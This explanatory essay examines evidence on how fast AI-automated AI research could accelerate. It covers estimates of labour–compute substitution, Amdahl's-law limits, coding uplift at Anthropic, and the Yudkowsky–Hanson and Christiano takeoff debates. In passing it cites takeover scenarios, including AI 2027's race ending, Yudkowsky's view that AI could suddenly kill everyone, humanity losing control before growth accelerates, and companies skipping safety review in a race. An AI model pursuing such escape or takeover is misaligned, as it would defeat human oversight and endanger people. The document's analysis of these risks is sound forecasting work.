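Whitfill and Wu then estimate σ from the spending of four AI companies. Their data run through 2024 and start in 2014 for DeepMind, 2016 for OpenAI, 2022 for Anthropic and 2023 for DeepSeek. They report 27 observations, each for one company in one year, although the years they list add up to 25.

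They assume that each company buys the cheapest combination of staff and compute that will get its research done, and that AI did none of the research before 2025. When chips get cheaper relative to staff, a company should buy more compute per employee, and σ determines how much more:

ln(research compute per employee) = σ × ln(wage / price of compute) + constant

If wages double relative to the price of compute, a company with a σ of 0.5 buys about 1.4 times as much compute per employee as before. With a σ of 2.58, it buys six times as much as before.

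The figure of 2.58 comes from their first version, which measures compute by the number of calculations. Calculations became much cheaper relative to wages over the period, and compute per employee rose by an even larger factor, so in this version labour and compute are strong substitutes. The standard error is 0.34, or 0.66 after allowing for errors in the data.

Their second version counts experiments instead of calculations. It assumes that a useful experiment has to be a certain fraction of the size of the company's largest training runs, so the number of experiments a company can run is proportional to its research compute divided by its training compute. Training runs grew faster than calculations got cheaper, so the price of a near-frontier experiment rose faster than wages. Companies did not respond by replacing experiments with staff. The estimate of σ is −0.10 (standard error 0.18).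 A negative σ is impossible in this model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, extra researchers achieve nothing without extra near-frontier experiments.

The two versions use the same companies and years but give opposite answers. Whitfill and Wu say the first has somewhat better data. They also point out that if the first version were correct, adding training compute to the equation should not have changed the estimate, but it did.

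The data can't settle the question, mainly because Whitfill and Wu had almost no information about research compute. According to one news report, OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training in 2024. Whitfill and Wu applied this ratio to every company in every year. If the true ratio were different but constant, the estimates would not change. But a constant ratio means that every company could run the same number of near-frontier experiments every year, and the second version is supposed to study that number.

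It also uses training compute on both sides of the second equation, once as a control and once, divided by three, as the measure of research compute. The estimate then depends only on whether companies with the same training compute had more or fewer staff when relative prices differed. This is very weak evidence about whether researchers can replace experiments, so the change between the two versions is a poor reason to reject the first.

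The real ratio may be very different. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that final training runs used 10% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 and experiments used the other 90%.

The other data have problems too. The headcounts include staff who do no research. Most of the wage figures come from job advertisements and salary websites, except those for DeepMind and for OpenAI's early years. The compute prices involve guesses about which chips each company was renting.

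Whitfill and Wu repeated the analysis with different data and methods. The second version's estimate stayed near or below zero. The first version's estimate was 2.30 for DeepMind alone and 1.49 for the years since 2020, but it fell to 0.89 when they calculated compute prices differently. They describe these results as qualitatively similar, but 0.89 is below 1, so with equal weights it would put a ceiling of about 325 on the speed of progress, whereas 2.58 implies no ceiling. Cunningham and colleagues, who include Whitfill and Wu, call the findings inconclusive.

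### Whether experiments must grow with the largest models

Suppose a company's chips can run 100 experiments a month, each using 1% as much compute as its largest training run. If its software becomes twice as efficient, the company can run 200 experiments a month on models as capable as the ones it tested before. But its largest model also improves, and the company can still run only 100 experiments a month that each use 1% as much compute as training that model.

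If experiments on the older, less capable models are still informative, better software eases the bottleneck by providing more experiments as well as more researchers. It does not ease the bottleneck if experiments have to stay at 1% of the largest run. Chan and colleagues treat this as the deciding question and describe the evidence as mixed.

Davidson gives two reasons to doubt that experiments have to grow in step with the largest training runs. First, researchers may learn to extrapolate from experiments that use a shrinking fraction of the company's compute. Second, the largest training runs have grown much faster than the world's supply of AI chips over the past decade, so the number of possible near-frontier experiments has fallen. Software progress didn't slow down over that period, as would be expected if those experiments were the bottleneck.

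Whitfill and Wu's second version has a term for extrapolation from small experiments to large runs. If experiments a thousandth the size of the largest run are reliable, the same chips can run a thousand times as many useful experiments. A fixed advantage doesn't affect whether progress keeps accelerating. But if AI systems kept getting better at extrapolating, that would have the same effect as adding chips.

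Extrapolating from small models has a mixed record. In 2020, Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI used fairly small models to derive scaling laws, formulas that predict how a model improves with more compute. The general approach worked and became standard, but their formula allocated too much of any extra compute to larger models and too little to training data. DeepMind published a correction in 2022, named after its Chinchilla model.

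Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) explain in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* that later research attributed the error partly to the small size of Kaplan's models and partly to how his team did the analysis. They estimate that a developer following the 2020 formula at 2023 compute levels would have needed 3.7 times as much compute for the same result. Automated researchers might have caught the mistakes in the analysis without larger experiments, but perhaps not the problems caused by the size of the models.

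Alex Paino, who helped train GPT-4.5, says that many ideas "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale". Anson Ho, who quotes him in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026), adds that small tests can also make good ideas look bad. For example, training a model as small as GPT-2 to reason step by step would probably have been a waste of time, but this kind of training became very valuable once models were larger.

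### Ways to learn more from the same chips

Abundant labour could reduce the need for compute in other ways. Davidson's list includes savings that AI 2027 also counts, such as running smaller experiments and stopping bad runs early, and adds better ideas and more efficient training software. A washing-machine factory has far less to gain from such changes and no real equivalent of a small-scale experiment, so he thinks estimates from manufacturing understate σ for AI research.

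He also has more general objections to borrowing those estimates:

- They come from settings where the ratio of labour to capital varied by about a factor of two, while an intelligence explosion could multiply labour by many thousands.
- They measure the effect of having more workers, but not of having cleverer or faster ones.
- They mostly cover short periods. Over longer periods, companies find new ways of working that suit the inputs they have, and σ seems to get closer to 1. Fast AI systems might reorganise their research in days or weeks.

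Davidson concludes that σ is most likely between 0.83 and 1 for AI research. He reaches this range partly by working backwards from how much unlimited superhuman labour would speed up software progress. He finds a speedup of less than tenfold implausible, and one of less than thirtyfold somewhat implausible. He bases these judgements on thinking about what such labour could do and talking to AI researchers, so they are the same kind of evidence as the polls on losing compute that AI 2027 uses.

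He adds that the exact value within this range makes little difference until labour has grown about 100,000-fold. That threshold seems too high, because with equal weights and 1,000 times as much labour, progress is 32 times as fast if σ is 1 but only 10 times as fast if σ is 0.83.

Sceptics can accept every item on Davidson's list and still argue that the savings are limited. If half of a company's experiments are wasted, eliminating the waste doubles its useful experiments, but only once. The savings would have to keep growing to offset ideas becoming harder to find. Fixing bugs and stopping bad runs early cannot provide such growth, but better extrapolation might, because each improvement lets researchers use still smaller experiments.

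Current AI agents also run out of improvements quickly, even when experiments are cheap. METR had an agent try to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model that hobbyists and researchers compete to train as fast as possible. Cunningham and colleagues report that the agent found its first improvements cheaply but made hardly any further progress after spending a few thousand dollars. Human labour costs about $2,500 for each 1% of speed-up, and its returns fall much more slowly. The agent's costs included its experiments, so a shortage of chips doesn't explain why it stalled. The result comes from a single run and may not apply to better agents, but it shows that a company can't yet replace missing experiments just by buying more AI labour.

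### Improvements that only pay off in large models

Limited compute could make ideas harder to test. It could also reduce the benefit of good ideas after researchers have found them, because some improvements, like the transformer, help large models most.

Gundlach and colleagues looked for improvements like this in the history of language models. An earlier study had estimated that training became 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. To find the sources of that gain, Gundlach and colleagues trained small transformers and removed newer components one at a time. They estimate that all the improvements they tested or found in other papers together raised training efficiency by a factor of less than 100 at small scale.

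They then compared transformers of different sizes with LSTMs, the older design that transformers replaced. An LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as a transformer to reach a modest level of performance, and 29 times as much to reach a higher level. By extrapolating this trend to the compute levels of 2023, they could account for a 3,360-fold total gain. On a logarithmic scale, 88% of that gain came from two changes, the switch to transformers and the Chinchilla correction.

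Much of what looks like steady progress from new discoveries may therefore be the growing benefit of two old ones. Gundlach and colleagues calculate that if a company invented nothing new and trained a larger transformer of the same design each year, its efficiency would appear to improve by 63% a year compared with an LSTM, but not at all compared with earlier transformers.

This weakens Davidson's argument based on the past decade. Software progress may have continued because training runs kept growing, rather than because researchers could manage with fewer near-frontier experiments. This also strengthens the case for lowering estimates of *r* based on years when compute was growing.

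The evidence has large gaps, however. The biggest model in these experiments had 29 million parameters, and the results for 2023 extrapolate across about five orders of magnitude of compute. Gundlach and colleagues did not test better training data themselves. They warn that a method may look unimpressive in small experiments but prove transformative at scale, so limited compute could prevent researchers from discovering it. But their own small experiments showed that transformers gain more from scale. Researchers might have noticed this early if they had measured how an advantage changes with size instead of measuring it at one size, although this is easier when they already know which design to test.

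Cunningham and colleagues describe an extreme case in which capability equals *T* × min(*A*, *T*), where *A* is the quality of algorithms and *T* is training compute. If *T* stays at 100, raising *A* from 10 to 100 makes the model ten times as capable, but raising it further has no effect until the company gets more chips.

They also suggest a way around this limit. Researchers may have found methods that suit large models because companies kept building larger ones. If the number of chips stopped growing, AI researchers would have a reason to look for methods that get more out of small training runs, as university researchers already do to some extent. Ho doubts that this would be easy, because if it were, people would probably have found such methods by now. University researchers have lacked compute for years, which gives his view some support.

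### Data, models and scale in 2026

*Pretraining progress is mostly data* (Patel and Han, 2026) provides the most direct new evidence. Patel and Han took published recipes for building models and public collections of training text from 2019 to 2025, then trained models on different combinations of the two. Over that period, better data made training 12 times as efficient, while better recipes made it 3.7 times as efficient.

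This gives some support to the idea that AI researchers could make progress with small experiments. The AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt pointed out to Patel and Han that automated researchers could test many changes to training data simply by training models on different versions of the data and comparing the results.

But data improvements found in small experiments may not help large models as much. Patel and Han think that a small model needs carefully selected text because it can't absorb much, whereas a large one can learn from almost everything and may do worse if strict filtering leaves too little text. They also think that better training recipes helped mainly by making very large training runs possible, which small experiments can't measure. Their largest runs used 10¹⁹ FLOP, about a two-millionth of the compute for GPT-4. At that size, efficiency improved about 1.6-fold a year, compared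 with the usual estimate of threefold, and they attribute part of the difference to gains that appear only at larger scale.

Ho expects compute to be a strong bottleneck, but he also sees evidence against this. AI improved considerably in the year before he wrote, even though training compute hardly grew, and he thinks the most likely explanation is better data. His best guess is that software efficiency now improves about tenfold a year rather than threefold, which would raise estimates of *r* several-fold if researchers are responsible for the improvement.

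Ho and Davidson emphasise different sides of the argument, but their forecasts overlap. Davidson gives a 10% to 40% chance that software efficiency could improve at least 100,000-fold in under a year without more hardware. Ho puts the chance of a similar event at about 15%. Both estimates are personal judgements about an extreme outcome. A tenfold or thirtyfold speed-up that then levels off would need much weaker assumptions.

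An experiment could measure the elasticity more directly. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that companies give research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and compute, then compare their progress. This would be expensive, but using AI agents for the extra labour would reduce the cost. A cheaper option is to ask research managers how much faster their teams would go with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

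Company budgets could also provide evidence on whether labour can substitute for experiment compute. As AI labour gets cheaper, the share of research spending that goes to labour, counting both people and AI, should grow if the two are substitutes and shrink if they are complements. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used to run coding agents had grown a hundredfold in six months. That looks like substitution, but the share started very low, and the agents may be replacing human labour more than experiments. Chan and colleagues want companies to report a breakdown of their research spending, which would help show which of these the agents are replacing.

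## Research tasks that resist automation

A shortage of chips could limit an intelligence explosion even if AI did all the labour. Until AI can do all of it, the work left to people is a second limit. The computer architect Gene Amdahl described this kind of limit in 1967, for programs that only partly benefit from extra processors. If a share *p* of a job becomes *s* times as fast and the rest stays the same, then

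overall speed-up = 1 / (1 − *p* + *p*/*s*)

Suppose a research project takes 100 days, and AI can't speed up 10 of them. If AI does the other 90 days' work 100 times as fast, the project takes 10.9 days. Making the AI another ten times as fast only reduces this to 10.1 days. The project will always take more than 10 days, so AI can't make it more than ten times as fast.

Amdahl's law makes AI 2027's multipliers look very demanding. If a superhuman coder made coding a hundred times as fast and nothing else sped up, research would become five times as fast only if coding had taken up 81% of research time. Second Thoughts' *When Decades Become Days*, a blog post about the scenario, reports that engineers spend a lot of their time on other things. At the later multiplier of 250, the tasks that AI can't speed up must have taken no more than 0.4% of the original time, or about ten minutes of a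 40-hour week. At 2,000, the limit is little more than a minute.

### Whether better experiments get around the limit

Kokotajlo and Lifland reply that the speed of today's tasks doesn't determine the speed of research. They imagine an AI that is brilliant at choosing experiments but worse than people at carrying them out. If carrying them out takes half of researchers' time and gets no faster, Amdahl's law seems to allow research to go at most twice as fast. But if the AI chooses experiments that are ten times as valuable, the same amount of work produces ten times as much progress.

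Researchers who choose their experiments better need fewer of them, which reduces the coding, waiting and checking that come with each experiment. Better choices don't reduce the tasks that come once with every advance, such as testing a finished model before using it.

Suppose an advance takes 20 experiments of four days each, followed by 20 days of tests on the finished model, for a total of 100 days. A system that chooses experiments four times as well needs only five, so the advance takes 40 days. Even if a single experiment were enough, the advance would take 24 days, 20 of them spent on tests.

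The reply also fails while people still choose the experiments. People would still make most of those choices with a superhuman coder, so the reply supports AI 2027's multipliers of 25 and above more than its first multiplier of 5. The higher multipliers also require the best possible experiments to be far better than the ones people choose now, and the researchers Forethought interviewed disagreed about whether they are.

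### Cheaper AI labour and AI that can do more tasks

Amdahl's law treats the share of automated work as fixed, but AI progress changes that share. Tadepalli (2026) models this in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* by separating two kinds of improvement. Capability is the share of research tasks that AI can do at all. Efficiency is how much work a given number of chips can do on those tasks, and it includes doing the same task better.

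The usual economic model of research treats research effort as a single quantity, so enough weak researchers can always replace a strong one. Tadepalli points out that, under this model, some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models.

In Tadepalli's model, research requires many kinds of task, and doing a lot of one kind only partly makes up for doing too little of another. The elasticity of substitution, σ, which here applies to kinds of task instead of labour and chips, is therefore below 1. If AI labour were unlimited, all the human researchers would work on the tasks that AI can't do, and the company's research capacity would reach a cap:

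maximum research capacity = *L* / (1 − α)^(1/(1 − σ))

*L* is the amount of human labour and α (alpha) is the automated share of tasks. If α is 0.9, people who used to cover all the tasks now cover a tenth of them, so each of those tasks gets ten times as much labour. As σ approaches 0, research requires every task in fixed proportions, which caps effective labour at 10*L*, the same limit as in Amdahl's law.

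At a σ of 0.5, the model averages the reciprocals of the labour on each task and inverts the result. The human tasks make up a tenth of all tasks and get ten times as much labour as before, so their reciprocal is 0.1. The reciprocals for the automated tasks are close to zero, so the average is 0.01 and the cap is 100*L*. Abundant work on the automated tasks partly makes up for the shortage of human work.

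The table shows how the cap rises with α. The last column uses 0.61, Tadepalli's central value for σ, which comes from Epoch AI's GATE model.

| Automated share (α) | Cap as σ approaches 0 | Cap at σ = 0.5 | Cap at σ = 0.61 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2*L* | 4*L* | 6*L* |
| 90% | 10*L* | 100*L* | 370*L* |
| 95% | 20*L* | 400*L* | 2,200*L* |
| 99% | 100*L* | 10,000*L* | 130,000*L* |

Halving the share of research tasks that still need humans doubles the cap on the research speedup when the elasticity of substitution between tasks (σ) is close to 0, and quadruples it when σ is 0.5. Automating the last few percent of tasks therefore raises the cap far more than automating the first half.

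A company can get near the cap only if it has enough AI labour. Suppose σ is 0.5 and the company's chips supply AI labour worth 50*L*. With 90% of tasks automated, research capacity is 38*L*. Automating 99% of tasks raises the cap a hundredfold, but capacity rises only to 51*L*, the total supply of human and AI labour. Making the AI ten times as efficient, with 90% of tasks still automated, raises capacity to 86*L*. Doing both raises it to 485*L*.

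A software intelligence explosion in this model therefore needs both kinds of improvement to outpace the growing difficulty of finding ideas. Tadepalli calculates a separate return for each, similar to the *r* of earlier models, and both must be above 1.

### Which limit Tadepalli finds tighter

Tadepalli estimates that the computing power needed to run AI at a fixed level of performance falls about 2.5-fold a year, while research staff at leading companies grows about 2.4-fold. These rates put the returns to efficiency research at 1.07, barely above the threshold.

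Capability is harder to estimate because nobody has a full list of research tasks. Anthropic's index of how much work Claude leads comes closest, but Anthropic published only overall shares. If the 26% of work that Claude led in August counts as automated, the cap at a σ of 0.5 is 1.8*L*. This understates AI's contribution because it leaves out the much larger share of work that people and Claude do together.

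Tadepalli instead uses METR's time horizons, assuming that AI can do every task shorter than its horizon and none longer. Tadepalli estimates how research work is spread across tasks of different lengths from the tasks METR uses to measure horizons. On these assumptions, each doubling of the horizon automates about 60% of the remaining human work. Counting only the 46% of horizon growth that comes from better software, capability returns are 3.45, well above 1.

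Tadepalli then ran 200,000 simulations with different values for the uncertain inputs. Capability and efficiency both had returns above 1 in 49% of them, only capability did in 37%, and only efficiency did in 7%. Efficiency had the lower returns in 80% of the simulations.

The input ranges only span the published evidence, so Tadepalli warns against reading the 49% as the probability of an explosion. In Tadepalli's view, the more robust finding is that efficiency is the more likely bottleneck. Knowing the rate of efficiency progress would remove 45% of the uncertainty about the outcome, more than knowing all the other inputs together. The estimates Tadepalli combines for this rate range from about 9% a year to 3.2-fold a year.

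If efficiency is the tighter limit, tasks that resist automation are a smaller obstacle than Amdahl's law suggests. But this depends heavily on using task length to measure what AI can't do. METR chose its tasks for testing AI, and they may include too few of the months-long projects that make up real research. With Tadepalli's lowest value for how quickly longer horizons automate work, capability returns fall to about 1.4, or to about 0.5 if σ is also zero.

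Some tasks may also resist automation for reasons unrelated to length. Deciding whether a result is worth following up can take a person ten minutes, and AI may still do it badly even when it can complete month-long programming projects. If 1% of the work is like this, α stops at 0.99 and the cap stops rising, however long the time horizon becomes.

The model also leaves out experiment compute and the possibility that AI does all the research. It includes superhuman research taste only as an efficiency gain, although AI 2027's response to the Amdahl's law objection depends on that taste.

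### What eight times as much code means for research

At Anthropic, one part of research has sped up much more than the rest. In the second quarter of 2026, its staff merged eight times as much code per day into its codebase as they averaged from 2021 to 2024. Anthropic says this figure is "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain".

In an analysis on METR's website, Kwa (2026) calculates what the eightfold increase implies for labour uplift, meaning how many times more work researchers get done with AI help. Kwa assumes that researchers used to spend half their time coding and that AI doesn't help with the other half. If σ between coding and other work is 1, the uplift is the square root of 8, or about 2.83.

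Changing σ from 0.5 to 2 raises the uplift only from 2.75 to 2.91. At a σ of 0.5, researchers who can code faster move much of their time to other work, so they must code 23 times as fast to produce eight times as much code. At a σ of 2, they spend most of their time coding and need to be only about five times as fast.

At a σ of zero, however, an eightfold increase should be impossible, because researchers could at most double their other work by giving it all their time, and would then need only twice as much code. Kwa concludes that coding and other work can partly replace each other, with a σ of at least 0.5. This assumes that researchers write code only when it is the best use of their time. Someone who doubts that assumption could just as reasonably conclude that much of the extra code has little value.

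Kwa considers several reasons why it might:

- AI may use more lines to do the same thing. In an experiment METR ran in early 2025, developers wrote about 1.8 times as many lines when they could use AI, though the confidence interval ran from 1.2 to 2.6. Correcting for this would reduce the eightfold increase to 4.4-fold.
- People use AI to write code that they would never have bothered to write themselves. Kwa's examples from METR include a tool that draws the dependencies between a project's tasks, and a complete reworking of a project's statistics for a single sanity check.
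- Researchers may write more code than is useful because doing it with AI is fun.

AI also probably speeds up unimportant code more than important code. Allowing for this lowers Kwa's estimate to between 2.3 and 2.7, and correcting for wordier code as well lowers it to about 2. If half of the new lines were padding and half of the rest were nearly worthless, useful code would only have doubled, and the uplift would be about 1.4. METR (2026) tried to address this problem with a survey that asked people separately how much faster they work and how much more value they produce.

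Kwa's central estimate is an uplift of about 2.5 from coding agents alone. Others at METR disagree with the assumptions and the conclusion. The true figure could be higher, because AI helps with more than code. If AI made the other half of the work 1.3 times as fast, the estimate of 2.83 would rise to 3.22.

An uplift in labour speeds up progress by a smaller factor, because progress also depends on compute. Kwa uses a formula from Ryan Greenblatt in which progress is proportional to labour to the power 0.55 times compute to the power 0.45. With the same compute, a labour uplift of 2.83 makes progress 1.77 times as fast. Doubling the pace would take a labour uplift of about 3.5, which in Kwa's simplest model requires about twelve times as much code.

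### Candidate bottlenecks

Faster coding can't remove the wait for experiments to finish. Kokotajlo and Lifland describe a typical month in which one large training run uses most of a company's compute and each research team does one small run a week. At a multiplier of 50, the company has to make a year's progress in the time one small run takes. It could shorten the runs by using more chips for each or training smaller models. It could also do many runs at once, but this is less useful when the result of one determines what to try next.

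Human data could also hold up progress, since people take time to write examples and grade answers. Kokotajlo and Lifland expect AI-generated data to ease this problem. That seems likely for code, where a program can often check the answer, but less likely for work whose quality only becomes clear in use. Second Thoughts gives the example of Waymo's driverless cars, which began honking at one another all night in a San Francisco car park, a problem their developers had not foreseen. AI 2027's schedule leaves little time for feedback from real use, or for biologists to help train a system supposed to surpass them. This is a stronger objection to the last stage of the takeoff, when AI becomes superhuman at everything, than to the automation of AI research, because an AI company can test research skills in its own work.

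Judging results may be harder to automate than either. Anthropic took 129 moments from real research sessions in which a researcher had gone off course, and asked models to suggest the next step. A separate copy of Claude, which could see how each session ended, rated Claude Mythos Preview's suggestion above the researcher's choice 64% of the time, compared with 51% for the best model five months earlier. But at 127 other moments, when the researcher had chosen well, it rated the models' suggestions higher only about 20% of the time. A model that improves bad decisions but worsens good ones can't replace the researcher unless someone can tell which decisions are bad. Choosing better experiments doesn't remove this bottleneck, because it requires the same judgement.

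Coordination becomes harder as each person produces more. Anthropic says its staff now come up with far more ideas, tools and projects than the company can pursue. Copies of an AI system could share findings much faster than people do, but managers would still have to keep up with the proposals as long as they decide which projects get chips. There is little evidence on how much this slows research. Anthropic suggests that organisations may get better at finding and fixing such bottlenecks.

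Review is already a bottleneck at Anthropic, where people can't check code as fast as Claude writes it. An automated reviewer now also reads every proposed change. Anthropic estimates that this reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its claude.ai website. Those bugs had all reached users despite the company's existing checks, so the result shows that AI review can catch bugs those checks miss, but not that it could replace human review.

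A company can choose to skip the delays caused by security and review, unlike the wait for a training run. A company in a close race has a reason to skip them, and the harm may not be visible until something goes wrong. OpenBrain accepts this kind of delay only in AI 2027's slowdown ending, when it goes back to models whose reasoning people can read.

METR assessed Anthropic in November and found no obvious bottleneck that would stop research from accelerating further over the next year, as Lorica reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026). But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR considered most informative, and much of the evidence concerns tasks with clear answers. Bottlenecks are also hard to notice when the speedup is small. If a task that AI can't speed up originally took 5% of the time, it takes up 10% of the total when research is twice as fast and half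 of the total when research is ten times as fast. In this example, improving the other tasks can never make research more than twenty times as fast.

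## How sudden and how large the change would be

Diminishing returns, scarce chips and tasks that are hard to automate all affect how fast automated research would go. How abrupt the change would be is a separate question, and people who argue about a "discontinuity" often mean different things by the word.

### Four meanings of "discontinuity"

Some people use "sudden jump" to mean a single step up, after which progress returns to its old pace. Others mean a lasting increase in the rate of progress, or progress that keeps accelerating. Still others mean a sudden effect outside the laboratory, such as a leap in economic output, even if the AI itself improved smoothly.

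The table shows how many times efficiency would have doubled since the start under different patterns of software progress. Each pattern starts from Eth and Davidson's estimate that efficiency now doubles every six months.

| Pattern | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 4 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old trend | 2 | 4 | 8 |
| One jump worth three years, then the old trend | 8 | 10 | 14 |
| Five times the old pace throughout | 10 | 20 | 40 |
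| Each doubling takes 11% less time than the last | 2.1 | 5 | 18 |

An accelerating curve can look like the old trend for a year or more. In this example, it overtakes the one-off jump about halfway through the fourth year.

AI 2027 mainly claims that AI progress keeps accelerating. In the calculation behind it, Kokotajlo and Lifland raise the progress multiplier smoothly from 5 to 2,000, so the curve is very steep but continuous. They also give a 15% chance that the first superhuman coder is already a superhuman AI researcher, in which case the multiplier could jump from about 3 to about 25. AI 2027 also claims that the effect on the world would be sudden. In its race ending, factories are producing a million robots a month within a year of superintelligence.

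AI progress can accelerate sharply even if the share of automated work grows smoothly. Astral Codex Ten explains Davidson's earlier model with an example in which AI does 1% of the work of building the next AI, then 2%, 5%, 50% and finally all of it. If AI did its share instantly, then by Amdahl's law progress would be 1% faster at first, twice as fast at 50%, ten times as fast at 90% and a hundred times as fast at 99%. Because the change is gradual at first and most of the acceleration comes at the end, it is hard to say when an intelligence explosion starts. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, argues in *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026) that recursive self-improvement has no exact starting moment, but that it is still useful to talk about the point where it has clearly begun.

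Progress could come in steps rather than smoothly because training a new model takes time. Chan and colleagues say the largest training runs can take three months or more. If every improvement had to wait for a new run, a company with a multiplier of 25 would make about six years of software progress between one model and the next. In AI 2027, OpenBrain avoids this delay by updating its model's weights every day. Chan and colleagues mention a similar option, improving the same model after its main training, but say it is unclear how far this can go.

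Progress that looked gradual inside the company could also look like a sudden jump to the public. OpenBrain keeps Agent-2 in-house and doesn't sell a version of Agent-3 until July 2027. By then it is making about a year of progress every month, so even with only three months between releases, the public would see several years of progress at once.

### Yudkowsky against Hanson

The older dispute was about whether a single project could quickly get far ahead of the rest of the world. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of AI, and the economist Robin Hanson debated this on a blog in 2008 and in person at the trading firm Jane Street in 2011. According to a sponsor's note in Patel's *Noam Brown* (2026), the firm planned a new panel on the question for October 2026, with Kokotajlo among the speakers.

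Yudkowsky thought that an AI able to improve its own design might go from unimpressive to far beyond human ability in weeks or even hours. He thought a small team with the right insight could set this off. One of his main precedents was human evolution. Human brains are a few times larger than chimpanzee brains and have much the same layout, but humans can do far more.

Hanson replied that powerful technologies combine many small innovations, and that any one team has to get most of these from others. An AI project that traded with the rest of the economy would grow along with it, while one that cut itself off would fall behind. He expected growth to speed up enormously at some point, as it had with farming and with industry, but across the economy rather than inside one project.

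AI development has not followed either picture closely. The leading systems came from companies spending billions on chips rather than from a small team with a secret. But these companies trained general systems on huge amounts of text instead of assembling them from thousands of specialised parts, which is closer to what Yudkowsky expected. Hanson also expected the first human-level AI to be copies of human brains running on computers. Machine learning has advanced much faster than brain copying, and Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* suggests this probably makes his position less relevant than it was in 2008.

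AI 2027 combines parts of both views. OpenBrain needs enormous resources and leads its rivals by only months, as Hanson might have expected, but the intelligence explosion happens inside the company before the wider economy has changed much.

### Christiano's case for a continuous takeoff

After Hanson, the main defender of gradual change was Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher. In *Takeoff speeds*, Christiano (2018) argued that a slightly worse version of a technology is easier to build, so somebody will usually build it first. He therefore expected a very powerful AI to come before an incredibly powerful one. The earlier system would already transform the economy and military power, leaving less for its successor to change.

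Unlike Yudkowsky, Christiano attributes the gap between humans and chimpanzees to a change in what evolution favoured. Evolution was not selecting chimpanzees for their ability to invent technology, so they were probably far worse at it than they could have been with similar brains. A small change in selection could then produce a large gain. AI companies try to make every system as useful as they can, so small changes should produce fewer such gains in AI.

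By Christiano's test, which the research group AI Impacts quotes, takeoff is slow if world output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles in a single year. The name "slow" is misleading, because doubling in four years takes growth of 19% a year, compared with about 3% in recent decades. The philosopher Nick Bostrom instead called a takeoff slow if it lasts decades or centuries, moderate if months or years, and fast if minutes to days. The year-long takeoff in AI 2027 is moderate by Bostrom's definition, but it would probably be fast by Christiano's test because the story has no four-year boom before the robots arrive.

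However, the test depends on the economy as well as on AI. *A slow takeoff might still look fast*, a post on the forum LessWrong, points out that AI could improve gradually but have little effect on total output until it is about to dominate the economy. Suppose AI produces 0.1% of world output and its contribution grows tenfold every year, while everything else grows by 3%. After two years, total output is only 16% higher. Soon after that, it begins its first one-year doubling. Takeoff is fast by Christiano's test, although AI's contribution grew at the same rate throughout.

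Yudkowsky rejected the test for another reason. In an exchange with Christiano, he said he expected the economy to grow by about 5% a year until AI suddenly killed everyone. Kokotajlo has also argued against measuring takeoff by economic output, because humanity could lose control of its future before growth speeds up. These criticisms are fair, but they make the fast view harder to test, because nothing unusual would happen in the economy beforehand.

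In 2021 Yudkowsky and Christiano looked for a nearer-term question on which they disagreed. Christiano's *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* records that he gave an 8% chance of AI winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, while Yudkowsky gave at least 16% to a similar challenge. AI reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025. This is weak evidence in favour of Yudkowsky's forecasting, by a factor of about two, because he had thought the result about twice as likely. A smooth trend that was steeper than Christiano expected would have led to the same result.

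In November 2026 Christiano told Patel, in *Paul Christiano* (2026), that there is perhaps a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year if developers don't slow down. If it arrived that soon and world output then doubled within a year, the takeoff would count as fast by the test he proposed in 2018, because output is growing far more slowly than the roughly 19% a year needed to double in four years.

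### Jumps in the history of technology

Both sides of this dispute appeal to history. In *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, expanded until 2020), AI Impacts tried to find out how often technologies have jumped. The investigation, which lists Kokotajlo among its authors, measures a jump by how many years of progress at the old rate arrive at once. Suppose a record stands at 600 and has been rising by 2 a year. If the next record, five years later, is 800, a hundred years of progress have arrived in five, so the discontinuity is 95 years.

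The researchers found 88 jumps of more than ten years in 38 trends, from 63 events. Many of these trends were too sparse or noisy for a jump to mean much. Only ten events clearly broke with the earlier trend by a century or more. They include the first great Egyptian pyramid, two transatlantic telegraph cables, the intercontinental missile and nuclear weapons. Before 1945, explosives took about a thousand years to go from half to twice the power of TNT per unit of weight. The first nuclear weapons were about 4,500 times as powerful as TNT by the same measure.

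*Discontinuous progress in history* (2020), a study led by Katja Grace, describes one cause of sudden jumps that may matter for AI. Ships held the record for the fastest Atlantic crossing until 1919. Aeroplanes had been getting faster for years, but none could fly the 1,600 miles without stopping. As soon as one could, the record speed roughly quadrupled. Planes' range had to improve gradually past a threshold before their gradual gains in speed could count. AI might similarly add little to research while people have to check everything it does, and then a great deal once it is reliable enough to work alone.

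A jump like this can be predictable. Grace thinks someone comparing the trends for rockets and planes could have predicted the leap in the speed of intercontinental weapons. For AI research, this is an argument for tracking how reliable AI is and how much human help it needs, as well as the speed of progress.

The counts don't directly give the probability of a sudden jump in AI progress. About a third of the trends contained at least one clear jump of a century or more of progress, but AI Impacts had chosen trends that looked likely to contain one. *A prior for technological discontinuities* found big discontinuities in 12 of 50 technologies. Its guess is that about 4 would meet AI Impacts' stricter standard, though it says even that may be too high.

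Some of the patterns support Christiano. Jumps were much more common in features such as the size of a ship than in measures closer to what people were trying to achieve. The 16 trends in product features had an average of 4.6 jumps each, compared with 0.7 for the other 22 trends. AI companies compete directly on how capable their systems are, which should make large gaps in capability rarer. The two AI trends in the study, chess and image recognition, had no jump of more than ten years, although the image-recognition data covered only two years before the 2012 breakthrough.

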